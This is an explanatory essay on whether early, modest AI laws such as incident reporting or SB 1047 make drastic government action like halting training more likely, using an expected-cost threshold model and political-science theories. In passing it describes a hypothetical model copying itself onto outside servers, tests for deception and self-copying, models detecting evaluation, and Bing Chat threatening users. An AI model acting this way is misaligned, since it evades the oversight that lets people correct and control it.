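# Whether early AI regulation makes large-scale government action on AI risk easier to trigger

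## What the question means and how a threshold for action works

Governments have so far regulated the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through modest laws that require companies to publish safety plans or report accidents but leave them largely free to build what they choose. Some people value these laws chiefly because they think a government that has already regulated AI will need less provocation to take drastic action, such as halting the training of new models or banning a class of systems. Others expect a weak early law to make drastic action harder, either by satisfying the demand for action or by rousing too much opposition.

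Suppose a state requires AI companies to report serious incidents to a public agency. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes one such scheme, in which a company would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would contain it and then strengthen defences against the next one. Two years after the law passes, a company reports that one of its models copied itself onto outside servers and ran there for a week before anyone noticed. The government orders all large training runs in the country to stop. The question is whether the government acted sooner, or more strongly, than it would have after the same incident without the law. The order alone can't settle this, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the law.

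### The terms

The reporting law in the example is *precedent-setting regulation*, an early and often modest law or order that first establishes that government may regulate an activity, and in what terms. The order to stop training is a *large-scale response*, meaning government action that directly constrains AI development. Licensing, ordered shutdowns and a treaty ban also qualify, but a research grant or a second reporting law does not, even if it gets a lot of publicity. The *threshold* is the level of perceived danger at which a government takes a large-scale response.

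Danger alone seldom produces a law. In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon described three more or less independent streams in government: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning the balance of parties and interests and the national mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this scheme to an older account of organisations, in which problems, solutions and participants exist separately and combine unpredictably. A *policy window* is a short period when attention, a ready proposal and political support coincide, so that a major policy change can pass. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows open and most close unused. They add that a solution may have to exist before attention arrives, because attention often shifts before officials can design one. This is one reason a law passed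 in quiet times might matter in a crisis.

A *focusing event* is a sudden, widely noticed event, such as a disaster, that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition from the political scientist Thomas Birkland. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of it, affect a definable place or community, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. AI fits the last condition badly because, unlike a plane crash, which everyone can see, a model's misbehaviour inside its developer's own computers becomes known to outsiders only if someone reports it.

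A *warning shot* is a focusing event involving AI that shows a larger danger while there is still time to act. The EA Forum wiki entry *Warning shot* uses the term more narrowly, for a global catastrophe that reduces the risk of an even worse one by raising concern, and calls lesser alarms "warning signs". The wider sense suits this question better because an early law could change how a government responds to events far short of a global catastrophe.

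### A model of the threshold

A small expected-cost model makes the idea of a threshold exact. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let p be the probability of catastrophe as the government perceives it, and L the loss that a catastrophe would bring. Let r be the share of that loss that a large-scale response would avert. C is the cost of acting, including the benefits of AI that the country forgoes, and K is political resistance, put on the same scale. The government acts when

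p × r × L > C + K

and the threshold is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

p* = (C + K) / (r × L)

With L = 1,000, r = 0.5, C = 30 and K = 20, the threshold is 50/500, or 0.10, so this government acts once it estimates the chance of catastrophe at more than one in ten. An early law can raise or lower this threshold.

| Situation | C | K | r | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early law | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
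| The law builds an agency, which makes later action cheaper | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| The law builds an agency and also handles part of the problem | 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| The law builds an agency and doubles resistance | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

The second row is the hopeful case. Inspectors, legal powers and working contacts with the companies already exist, so a halt is easier to organise. In the third row the same agency exists, but the law has already dealt with part of the danger, so a drastic measure would avert less harm and the gain disappears. This is *substitution*, in which a weak measure reduces demand for a strong one because the problem seems to be dealt with. Substitution need not be bad, since a government ought to be slower to take drastic steps if the early law really has removed some of the danger. It is harmful when officials believe that r has fallen and it has not.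 The last row shows backlash. Companies that ignored politics before the law now employ lobbyists, and the threshold ends up higher than if the legislature had done nothing.

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) use nearly the same arithmetic without the term for political resistance. They estimate that yearly American spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by $75 billion after September 11, 2001, and that an attack on that scale causes $200 billion in losses. If the extra spending halves the risk, it breaks even only if the country would otherwise suffer at least 75/(0.5 × 200) = 0.75 such attacks a year, or three every four years. They judged that rate implausible and concluded that the government had spent more than the added security was worth.

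That history is a reason not to read the model as a description of how governments decide. After a shock, politicians may fear blame for inaction more than the cost of acting, which makes K negative. At K = −20, with everything else as in the first row, the threshold drops from 0.10 to 0.02. That eight-point drop is much larger than the two points the agency takes off the threshold, so an early law could matter a good deal after a moderate incident but hardly at all after a disaster.

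Economic valuations offer another way to assess K. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If officials believed AI posed comparable risks and weighed them in the same way, they would already be spending heavily to reduce them. So either they think p is low or resistance is high, and cost alone does not explain their restraint. However, the calculation covers spending on safety, and a halt would also lose any benefits the halted systems might have brought.

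Some of the resistance to large-scale government action comes from competition with other countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. For evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty, pausing becomes the better choice under the paper's payoffs when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of winning if the rival pauses, or nearly 9 times if the rival races. A domestic reporting law would do little to change the threshold that applies when the rival races.

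### Lowering the threshold and seeing more

A reporting law can also lead to action by changing p, without changing the threshold. People on both sides of the argument confuse these two effects, and an example from medicine helps distinguish them. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two cut-off probabilities for a doctor who suspects a disease: one at which it becomes worth running a test, and a higher one at which it is better to treat without testing. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter on the method, gives the example of a patient with a suspected clot in the lung who is allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. Many doctors would start treatment at a probability of only 5 to 10 percent. A safer drug would lower that threshold, while a better test would change only the doctor's estimate of the probability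 of a clot. The chapter's rule is that a test is useful only if its result could move the estimate across the treatment threshold.

An incident report can push a government past its threshold by raising p, its estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose p starts at 0.03, and an incident of the reported kind is three times as likely if AI development is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the report raises the odds from 3:97 to 9:97, so p becomes about 0.085. A government whose agency has lowered its threshold to 0.08 now acts, while one with a threshold of 0.10 does not. If no law requires the report and the company keeps quiet, p stays at 0.03 and neither government acts.

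Two years of mandatory reporting that turn up nothing serious should lower p, and a government that updates honestly cannot expect p to rise on average. But more information can still change the chance that the government acts, in a direction that depends on where p starts. If p is below the threshold, the government would not have acted anyway, so more information can only make action more likely, whereas it can only make action less likely if p is already above the threshold.

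In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it through rules such as registration, risk assessments and incident reports. They argue that scientific uncertainty can justify delaying substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation quickly, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They answer the objection that such rules are a slippery slope by arguing that if stricter laws follow, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, not because the earlier rules made those laws inevitable.

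This answer attributes the whole effect to p, which seems too simple. An agency that collects reports also has staff, legal authority and contacts. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that such capacity takes so long to build that a government which waits for certainty may have no time left to prepare. If so, having the agency in place lowers C when a crisis comes, regardless of what its reports contain. Incidents so public that everyone learns of them at once can separate the two effects. In those cases a reporting law adds little to p, so any difference it makes to the response must come mostly through the threshold.

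### Whether, how soon, how large and in which direction

A government's response to a shock has several dimensions, and an early law may affect only one of them. The government may not respond at all. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but do not often change policy. By contrast, DeLeo and colleagues recount how the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

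Speed matters because the terms in the model change while a government waits. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that proof of danger may arrive only after intervention has become costlier or less effective. Waiting for stronger evidence may therefore raise the threshold that the evidence has to meet. For example, if delay cuts r from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold in the first row of the table doubles to 0.20.

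DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters are small in scale and do little more than send extra money to existing institutions. The model treats "acting" as a single thing, but possible responses differ in their difficulty, the resistance they meet and their benefits. An agency that receives incident reports makes inspections much easier to carry out but hardly helps with a treaty ban. It is quite possible for an early law to make modest follow-up laws easier and leave a halt to training no more likely than before.

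An AI incident could also convince a government that it must build AI faster than its rivals. Americans took the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 as a warning and, as *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts, rushed to compete. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a terrorist making a bioweapon with the help of AI, after which AI companies argue that they must hurry to build better defences. It also recalls that the United States responded to the attacks of September 11 by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. It argues that people with a plan ready decide what a shock is used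 for. A precedent-setting law is one such plan, but so is a programme to subsidise data centres.

### Why cause is hard to show

In a hypothetical group of ten countries, public worry about AI rises steadily at different rates. Each legislature passes a weak law when perceived danger reaches 0.04 and a strong one when it reaches 0.10, and the weak laws have no effect on anything. An observer would find that every country with a strong law had passed a weak one first, and that countries with weak laws were more likely than the rest to pass strong ones later. Neither finding would show that weak laws lead to strong ones, because rising worry is a common cause of both kinds of law.

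Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, and their evidence includes the American executive order of October 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. They may well be right about the trend. But if early measures are symptoms of rising concern, that concern would also help cause a later halt, whether or not the measures did. The cause of the concern is also unsettled. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, an online essay, calls the causal mechanism behind the surge in AI laws unknown and makes the educated guess that it is some mixture of striking technical breakthroughs and public attention.

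The error can also go the other way. An industry that fears a strict law may support a mild one to prevent it, in which case mild laws will cluster where strict ones were close to passing. If few strict laws follow, the mild laws may have blocked them, or the industry may have been powerful enough to stop them anyway. The most informative comparisons are between places with similar levels of concern, where an early law passed in some and failed in others for an unrelated reason, such as a single vote or a governor's veto.

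## What people in the AI debate claim about early rules

Much of the argument about early AI rules grew out of a California bill, SB 1047. As the Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin explained in *California's AI safety bill is under fire* (2024), the bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of the largest AI models if they failed to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm or could not shut their models down in an emergency. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Its immediate effect would have been modest, because it mostly turned the leading companies' existing promises into legal duties, so supporters and opponents argued largely about what would come after it.

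### A tripwire for officials

The technology executive Emmett Shear had asked supporters of SB 1047 for the exact chain of events by which the bill would make the world safer. A forum post, *What is SB 1047 for?* (2024), offers one. Researchers first devise tests that show whether a model can deceive its overseers, copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. Companies continue unobstructed as long as their models lack these abilities. When the first model shows one of them, officials ask the company how it knows the model is safe. The company produces a plan that is probably poor, and a state board tells the attorney general what is wrong with it. Development then stops until companies have plans that make sense to officials. Later, outside researchers invent much harder tests, which can show that a model capable of scheming is still safe, and legislators write those tests into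 law.

The weakest step is the one where the government stops the company from building the model. Under the original bill the attorney general could have refused permission, but the post concedes that after amendments a refusal would have taken further political work. In the expected-cost model, the original version would have lowered K, political resistance at the moment of decision, because legislators would have agreed to the refusal years in advance. The amended version would have acted mainly on p, the government's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, by showing officials a worrying test result when they had to decide. It also depended on the tests working, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

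One commenter on the post saw the bill as preparation for an emergency. The commenter feared that governments would react only after companies had built very capable models with poor security, leaving every country with little choice but to race on. Safety plans filed with the state would give officials earlier information and make it somebody's job to assess the plans. Giving somebody that job lowers C, the cost of acting, even if the plans reveal nothing alarming. The commenter also wanted officials to ask companies when a full shutdown would be necessary and how anyone would carry it out. But the commenter expected companies to write long, pleasant documents that committed them to very little, unless the government hired people who could recognize such documents and employees had a safe way to report misleading ones.

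Commenters disagreed about when such a law would matter most. One thought it would help mainly after a disaster that did not end civilisation, such as a terrorist using AI to attack critical infrastructure, because the state could use the law to hold companies liable and enforce stricter standards. Without such a warning shot, this commenter expected the law to make little difference. Another replied that a serious warning shot would make regulation much easier to pass anyway. On that view, the law would matter more if warnings were weak or absent, because it gives agencies more chances to notice trouble beforehand.

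They were partly talking about different things. In the expected-cost model, a lower threshold matters after a moderate incident but hardly at all after a disaster, so the reply is right about whether a government acts after a disaster. But the law could still shape what the government does. A third commenter imagined a company that had falsely told the state it had a shutdown procedure and now faced a lawsuit over hundreds of deaths. Other companies would become more careful. That is a real benefit, but a lawsuit is a much weaker measure than a halt to training, and a legislature with one guilty company to punish might feel less need to restrain the rest.

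### Terms that later laws can reuse

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI demanded little of companies. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a forum discussion, a commenter argued that the order's demands mattered less than the concepts it introduced into American law, including "model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) and "compute thresholds" (the amounts of computation above which rules apply). The commenter later made the same case for SB 1047, using fire-safety standards for restaurants as a comparison. A legislature can pass a new standard fairly easily because many laws already mention restaurants, officials keep track of where they are, and every politician knows what one is. It would be much harder if legislators first had to explain what a restaurant is.

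This is a claim about C, because once the terms exist, officials can more easily draft a law and work out whom it covers. Familiar terms may also lower K a little, if legislators are less wary of ideas they know. This would help most in a crisis, when there isn't time to argue over definitions for months. Still, definitions are probably a small part of what makes a halt to training difficult. Researchers also used all these terms before governments did, so legislators could have borrowed them quickly without any earlier law.

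A bad definition can do harm too. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* points out that this figure looked obsolete within months, after the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Changing the figure would have required a new bill. The European Union's AI Act has a similar problem, because it regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. If later legislators copy a definition that misses the dangerous systems, a drastic measure that uses it averts less harm, so r falls and the threshold rises. The essay proposes letting an agency write and update the definition, which gives unelected officials more power.

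Lin accepted that some of the industry's objections to the bill had merit, but he wanted Newsom to sign it anyway because a first law "establishes the legitimacy of AI regulation". He argued that opponents would have good reason to help fix an imperfect law already in force, but little reason to work on any alternative after a veto. He also thought a veto would signal that no regulation was acceptable until a catastrophe happened. All of this concerns K. His prediction about the veto did not hold up well, since California and New York have both passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. But these laws mainly require transparency, so the veto may have affected the strength of the first law more than whether one passed.

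### Weak laws as a step towards a ban

Some people who want an international ban on superintelligence support weak laws in the meantime. A ban would need regulators who know which companies can build advanced systems and where the necessary chips are, so a law under which regulators start monitoring either one lowers C. Published safety tests and whistleblower protection make people more likely to find out about frightening behaviour, which changes p. Politicians who have already voted for one AI law may also find a stronger one less outlandish, which would lower K.

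On this account, some weak laws are much more useful than others. Governments can later use capability test results to trigger a mandatory shutdown. Requiring companies to announce large training runs achieves little by itself, but no government could limit such runs without knowing about them. Incident reporting depends on luck, since there may be no incident before it is too late, or nobody may detect one that occurs. Requiring companies to publish and follow safety plans could even backfire if they respond by writing plans that commit them to nothing.

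Weak laws also have drawbacks for these campaigners. Working on a reporting law takes time away from working on a ban. This could be a serious loss for a small organisation that runs the campaign for the law, but a statement of support takes only an afternoon, and the Californian and New York bills were not competing with stronger ones. Legislators who have just passed one AI law may also ask why they need another. This regulation fatigue is a form of substitution, which works through r. Campaigners may also confuse the public if they demand a worldwide halt and a modest transparency rule at the same time.

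Nobody has shown which of these effects is larger. Strong rules have followed weak ones in some cases but not others, and a general shift in attitudes could explain the cases where they did. Experiments on whether people who grant a small request later grant a larger one gave mixed results. A campaigner who thinks time is short can reasonably conclude that strong laws deserve most of the effort, and that weak ones are worth supporting when doing so takes little work.

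### Opponents who also expect a precedent

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, opposed SB 1047 in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), partly because it would set a precedent for regulating new technologies "based on almost entirely speculative risks". He expected many promising technologies in the coming decade and did not want legislators to get into the habit of regulating them this way. In the model, his objection is that the bill would lower K for AI and all later technologies, so governments would act when the true danger was slight.

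Others expected the regulators themselves to cause the expansion. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen warned that regulators, once they exist, look for things to regulate. Strange Loop Canon, a newsletter whose author also opposed the bill, disputed the argument that legislators should pass a minimal law and build on it. It compared regulatory attention to a supertanker, because lawmakers who regretted acting slowly on social media already wanted to regulate more, and a law that pointed them in the wrong direction would be hard to correct. Ball later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also runs a podcast, that "regulation invites path dependency" and might lock society into a poor arrangement. This differs from his complaint about precedent. A law that locks in a bad design lowers r, and may leave a government with many rules but little ability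 to deal with the actual danger.

So Lin and Ball largely agree that a first law makes later ones easier, but differ on whether that would be good. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because supporters and opponents of a modest bill both have a motive to describe it as the start of something big, whether good or terrible. Neither side would have gained much by saying that SB 1047 would probably change little.

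Ball's argument about timing, which doesn't depend on the precedent, was that people who feared waiting had to believe three things at once. The first, which he found the most believable, was that models would leap from being able to do little harm to being able to do catastrophic harm. The second was that those models would be out of control, because their makers published them freely or guarded them badly, or because a malicious group had built its own. The third was that governments would stay indifferent while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months. He thought the third was plainly wrong. Governments took control of daily life within weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he argued that the federal government could use the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to seize an AI company's computers and intellectual property. In the model, this means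 that strong evidence raises p far above any plausible threshold, and C is already low enough because the powers exist.

Requiring that governments be indifferent is too strict, because even an alarmed government could fail if it acted too late or if nobody on its staff understood what it was trying to stop. Ball wrote that the federal government "tends to lash out aggressively" when it feels threatened. He meant this as reassurance that the government would respond, but it is less reassuring about whether the government would respond well.

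American policy in June 2026 partly supported Ball's argument. According to a Reuters report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026), the government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. The government cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details, and the company said it would disable the models for everyone. The government had acted abruptly with existing export-control powers, as Ball's argument would suggest, but the order restricted the use of models rather than their development. Its general policy was much milder. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that a senior White House official suggested a licensing scheme like the one for new medicines, that industry and other officials resisted, and that the final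 order relied on voluntary sharing of models. Ball criticised the federal limits on access, arguing in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government allows to use a model.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) replied to Ball and others who say that catastrophic risk calls for targeted rules and then oppose each bill that contains some. He pointed out that many of their objections, such as vague terms and limited enforcement budgets, apply to any law. He thought Congress was unlikely to offer something better, so rejecting a decent state bill would probably lead to a worse law or none. Most of this argument is about the law's direct value and does not depend on any claim about thresholds. But Salib also expected other states to copy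 a well-drafted first law rather than invent incompatible ones, which would lower C for them and make it more important to draft the first law well.

Salib answered the worry about lock-in by saying that if bad state laws did multiply, Congress could still preempt them, meaning override them with federal law. That may be too confident. *Radical Optionality* notes that only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, and concludes that Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban on state AI laws once it had passed one. The same inertia could keep Congress from overriding a bad state law, although the essay treats preemption as realistic when a federal rule on the same subject replaces the state one.

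### A false sense of security

The best-known substitution argument is in Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous, and that such a law "could give the public a false sense of security". In the model, this is the harmful kind of substitution, in which people wrongly believe that a law has lowered p or r.

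Newsom offered no evidence that the public would react this way. His objection also concerns the bill's scope more than its weakness, so it would not apply to a law that covered small models too. He preferred laws on specific, known AI risks and wrote that he had signed more than a dozen in the previous 30 days. Those laws could just as easily have persuaded Californians that the state had AI under control.

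Newsom also wanted rules that considered where and how people use a system. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi answered that this approach lets companies develop unsafe systems and then bans certain uses of them, with no way to enforce the ban on users or on the systems themselves. If that is right, use-based laws would do little to prepare officials to halt training, because officials would gain little experience with how companies develop AI. Newsom still agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he insisted that any framework rest on empirical evidence.

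### The danger of waiting

Casper and colleagues criticize that insistence on evidence and quote Newsom's message as an example of it. Ball and Newsom both assume that evidence of danger will appear if the danger is real. Casper and colleagues reply that the companies with most of the evidence have reasons to withhold it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise engineers against putting worries about a product in writing, because an opposing lawyer might find the email. Experience can also mislead, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

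They therefore propose 15 goals for rules that produce evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute. They claim that such rules affect p and could raise or lower it. Their disagreement with Ball depends on whether dangerous abilities would become obvious to outsiders without these rules. OpenAI and other developers had begun to report malicious uses of their models voluntarily, which supports Ball's view. But companies choose what to report voluntarily, and they have the least reason to publish what would most alarm a regulator.

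Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that even a government with good evidence may no longer be able to act on it. The plan he considers would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and have countries verify one another's compliance. He lists 15 developments that could defeat such a plan and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse.

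One is progress in algorithms, which, by the estimates he cites, cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability by 3-fold to 60-fold each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then in three years training it in the same time would take about 3,700 of the same chips at the slow rate and less than one at the fast rate. Inspectors could probably find 3,700 chips in one place, but they could not find a single chip.

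Another is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. A company cannot prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train may run on a few. Enforcing a halt after such a model existed would mean policing small clusters as well as giant data centres.

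In the model, delay raises the threshold through both C and r. It probably raises K too, since Barnett expects AI companies to gain influence and the public to grow more dependent on their products. Early measures can hold the threshold down. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or which model will be the first too dangerous to train, so Barnett advises governments to act before the signals are clear.

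Barnett's argument supports some early rules much more than others. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacture concentrated in a few places, talk to their rivals and develop ways to monitor what chips are doing. A law that makes companies publish safety plans does none of this, and overlaps only with his call for governments to track AI capabilities through mandatory reports, whistleblower protection and possibly audits. A country could pass several such laws and still lose the ability to stop a training run.

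In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock also worry that governments will act too late, but they consider an international ban on frontier development a bad policy with no realistic chance in the near future. They want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later, by hiring experts, collecting information and testing models. They argue that little of this would burden companies. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on, so at least some early measures are easy to undo.

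They expect this capacity to lower C and to make a government less heavy-handed in an emergency, because it would have other choices. In the model, a narrow measure would avert most of the harm, leaving a smaller r for a drastic one. If they are right, early capacity makes a response of some kind more likely but a halt to all training less likely, which matters both to companies that fear a ban and to campaigners who want one.

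Readers might still object that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the regulators, and that powers to gather information are not easily abused. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them against companies it disliked. This makes their plan safer but less useful to anyone who wants a halt, since emergency powers would lower C the most. Bullock (2026) later conceded that he could not promise that governments would never misuse the new authorities. He still thought companies might want a capable regulator, because without one the government could not respond competently to a sudden surge in public demand for regulation.

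All of these people assume that something will eventually persuade governments that the danger is serious, and many expect it to be a disaster. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* says it is quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response. One reason, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, is that people may draw the wrong lesson from a survivable disaster, since an AI clumsy enough to cause one is probably much weaker than the kind that could kill everyone.

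David Krueger, one of the three researchers who made the argument about evidence standards, denies that governments need a disaster before they act. He has watched concern about AI grow for more than 15 years and says it grew very fast in 2026. He thinks job losses could create the political will to stop AI without any catastrophe. He also thinks most people are inattentive rather than indifferent, so a smaller incident or a public statement by experts might be enough. His main point is that the usual comparisons with other industries are misleading, because politicians' own lives were seldom at stake in those industries and they could wait for a disaster. If they understood that one AI incident could kill everyone, including them, he thinks they would treat it like a possible war with a rival power. This is a claim about p and L, the loss from a catastrophe as officials perceive it, and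 it implies that early laws are at most a contributing factor. A reporting law might help officials understand the danger, but a good briefing might do the same.

One reader objected that most people's beliefs on such matters are emotional and change only after something visceral, but thought a vivid fictional scenario might change them as effectively as a real disaster. Krueger prefers the precedent of nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. He notes that after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. They went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

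## Theories of how one law makes the next easier or harder

Lin and Ball both expected a first AI law to make later ones easier to pass, while Newsom feared that a law with the wrong scope would make people complacent. Political scientists and lawyers had debated these possibilities for decades before anyone proposed an AI law, mostly in connection with welfare, guns, wars and budgets. Some of their theories predict that one law makes the next easier to pass, others predict that it makes the next harder, and several allow for both, depending on what the first law does and who notices it.

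### Windows and spillover

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) largely on interviews. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, he interviewed more than 240 people who took part in federal policymaking, mainly on transport and health. Problems reach officials through statistics, focusing events and complaints about existing programmes. Meanwhile, specialists circulate policy ideas for years, and an idea tends to survive if it looks workable and affordable and fits the specialists' values. Someone still has to join the problem, policy and politics streams. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, an advocate who keeps a favourite proposal ready and attaches it to whatever problem has just caught officials' attention.

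According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, Kingdon thought a policy window can open because of a new problem, a new definition of an old problem, a change of government or a shift in the national mood. He thought it shuts when somebody appears to have fixed the problem, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, people decide the effort is going nowhere or no single proposal emerges.

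An early AI law could contribute to all three streams, since incident reports supply statistics, regulators work out proposals and the campaign for the law builds a coalition. But advocates can get much of this without passing a law. Kingdon described a long period of "softening up", in which advocates get people used to an idea through speeches, hearings and bills that fail. SB 1047 may have softened up California's legislators even though Newsom vetoed it.

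*Spillover* is the effect by which a successful law on one matter makes a similar law on another matter more likely. Kingdon thought that the first law in a field establishes a principle, after which people argue about how far the government should go rather than whether it should act. Officials get used to the new arrangement, and the inertia that protected the old policy now protects the new one. Politicians also like to repeat a success, and advocates can cite it. The political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, quoted in *Spill over*, a page of notes on the idea, emphasizes the role of people. He says spillover happens when entrepreneurs manage to move a winning coalition from one issue to another. He adds that later researchers linked it to overlaps between institutions, which are common in the European Union.

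American transport deregulation is a standard example of one law making the next easier. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, then trucking and the railways in 1980, and supporters of the later laws could point to cheaper flights. However, Congress had already loosened some railway rules in 1976. A general turn against economic regulation could have produced all of these laws in roughly this order, so the sequence is only weak evidence that the airline law led to the later ones.

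Kingdon's theory also includes the opposite effect. A new law can close the policy window on its own subject, because the problem now looks solved, while opening one on related subjects. How a reporting law affects the chances of a halt to AI training therefore depends heavily on whether people see the halt as a related subject or as the same one. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write that Kingdon designed his framework for problems that people can think about in more than one way, and AI risk is such a problem. A legislator who voted for a transparency law to deal with "AI safety" may feel that the matter is closed, while one who thought of it as a law about corporate honesty may regard runaway AI as a separate problem that nobody has dealt with yet.

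The theory doesn't predict which view will win. Kingdon's evidence is also limited, because interviews with insiders show only what they believed had moved a bill. Like outsiders, they can't observe what would have happened without the earlier law.

### How a small step can lead to a large one

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh broke down how one decision can lead to another. He defined a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later bring about decision B, which that person opposes. This can happen even when a clear line could be drawn between A and B, because other voters may not choose to draw it there. His main example is the claim that registering guns leads to confiscating them. People who want a halt to AI training can use the same analysis to identify first steps that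 might make a halt more likely.

The most concrete mechanism is that one law can make a later one easier to carry out, even if nobody's opinions change. For example, a government that wants to confiscate guns without knowing who owns them has to search every home, rely on informers or accept that many people will ignore the law. If guns are registered, the government knows where to look. Registration may also remove a legal obstacle. The American constitution forbids general searches, but a judge might accept an entry in the register as a good enough reason to search one owner's home.

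Volokh shows how the votes could work with an example about street cameras. Suppose 20 percent of voters oppose all cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30 percent think the system costs too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would then get 42 percent and fail, while one for plain cameras would get 14 + 42 = 56 percent and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding the software costs almost nothing, so all 60 percent support it. The voters who supported plain cameras but opposed face recognition have then helped bring it about.

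Making B cheaper makes no difference if most voters would reject it even at no cost, or if a court would strike it down. Legislators can also design A so that it can't be used for B, for instance by buying cameras that can't run the software. And if A goes badly, voters may doubt that the government could manage B. When Volokh republished his 2003 article in Reason's *Slippery Slope June*, he noted that the Supreme Court had since held gun confiscation unconstitutional in *D.C. v. Heller* (2008), although only by five votes to four. In AI policy, the closest equivalent of a gun register is a register of large chip clusters or training runs.

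A law can also change attitudes. Most people have no time to study most questions, so they treat the law as evidence. Someone who knows little about the drug peyote may conclude that it is dangerous because Congress probably had grounds for banning it. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracts rose from 43 to 57 percent when interviewers told people that Congress had already enacted them. Some campaigners count on this effect. Reason's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban. He called a ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic" but supported it because it would get the public used to regulation before the government confiscated guns.

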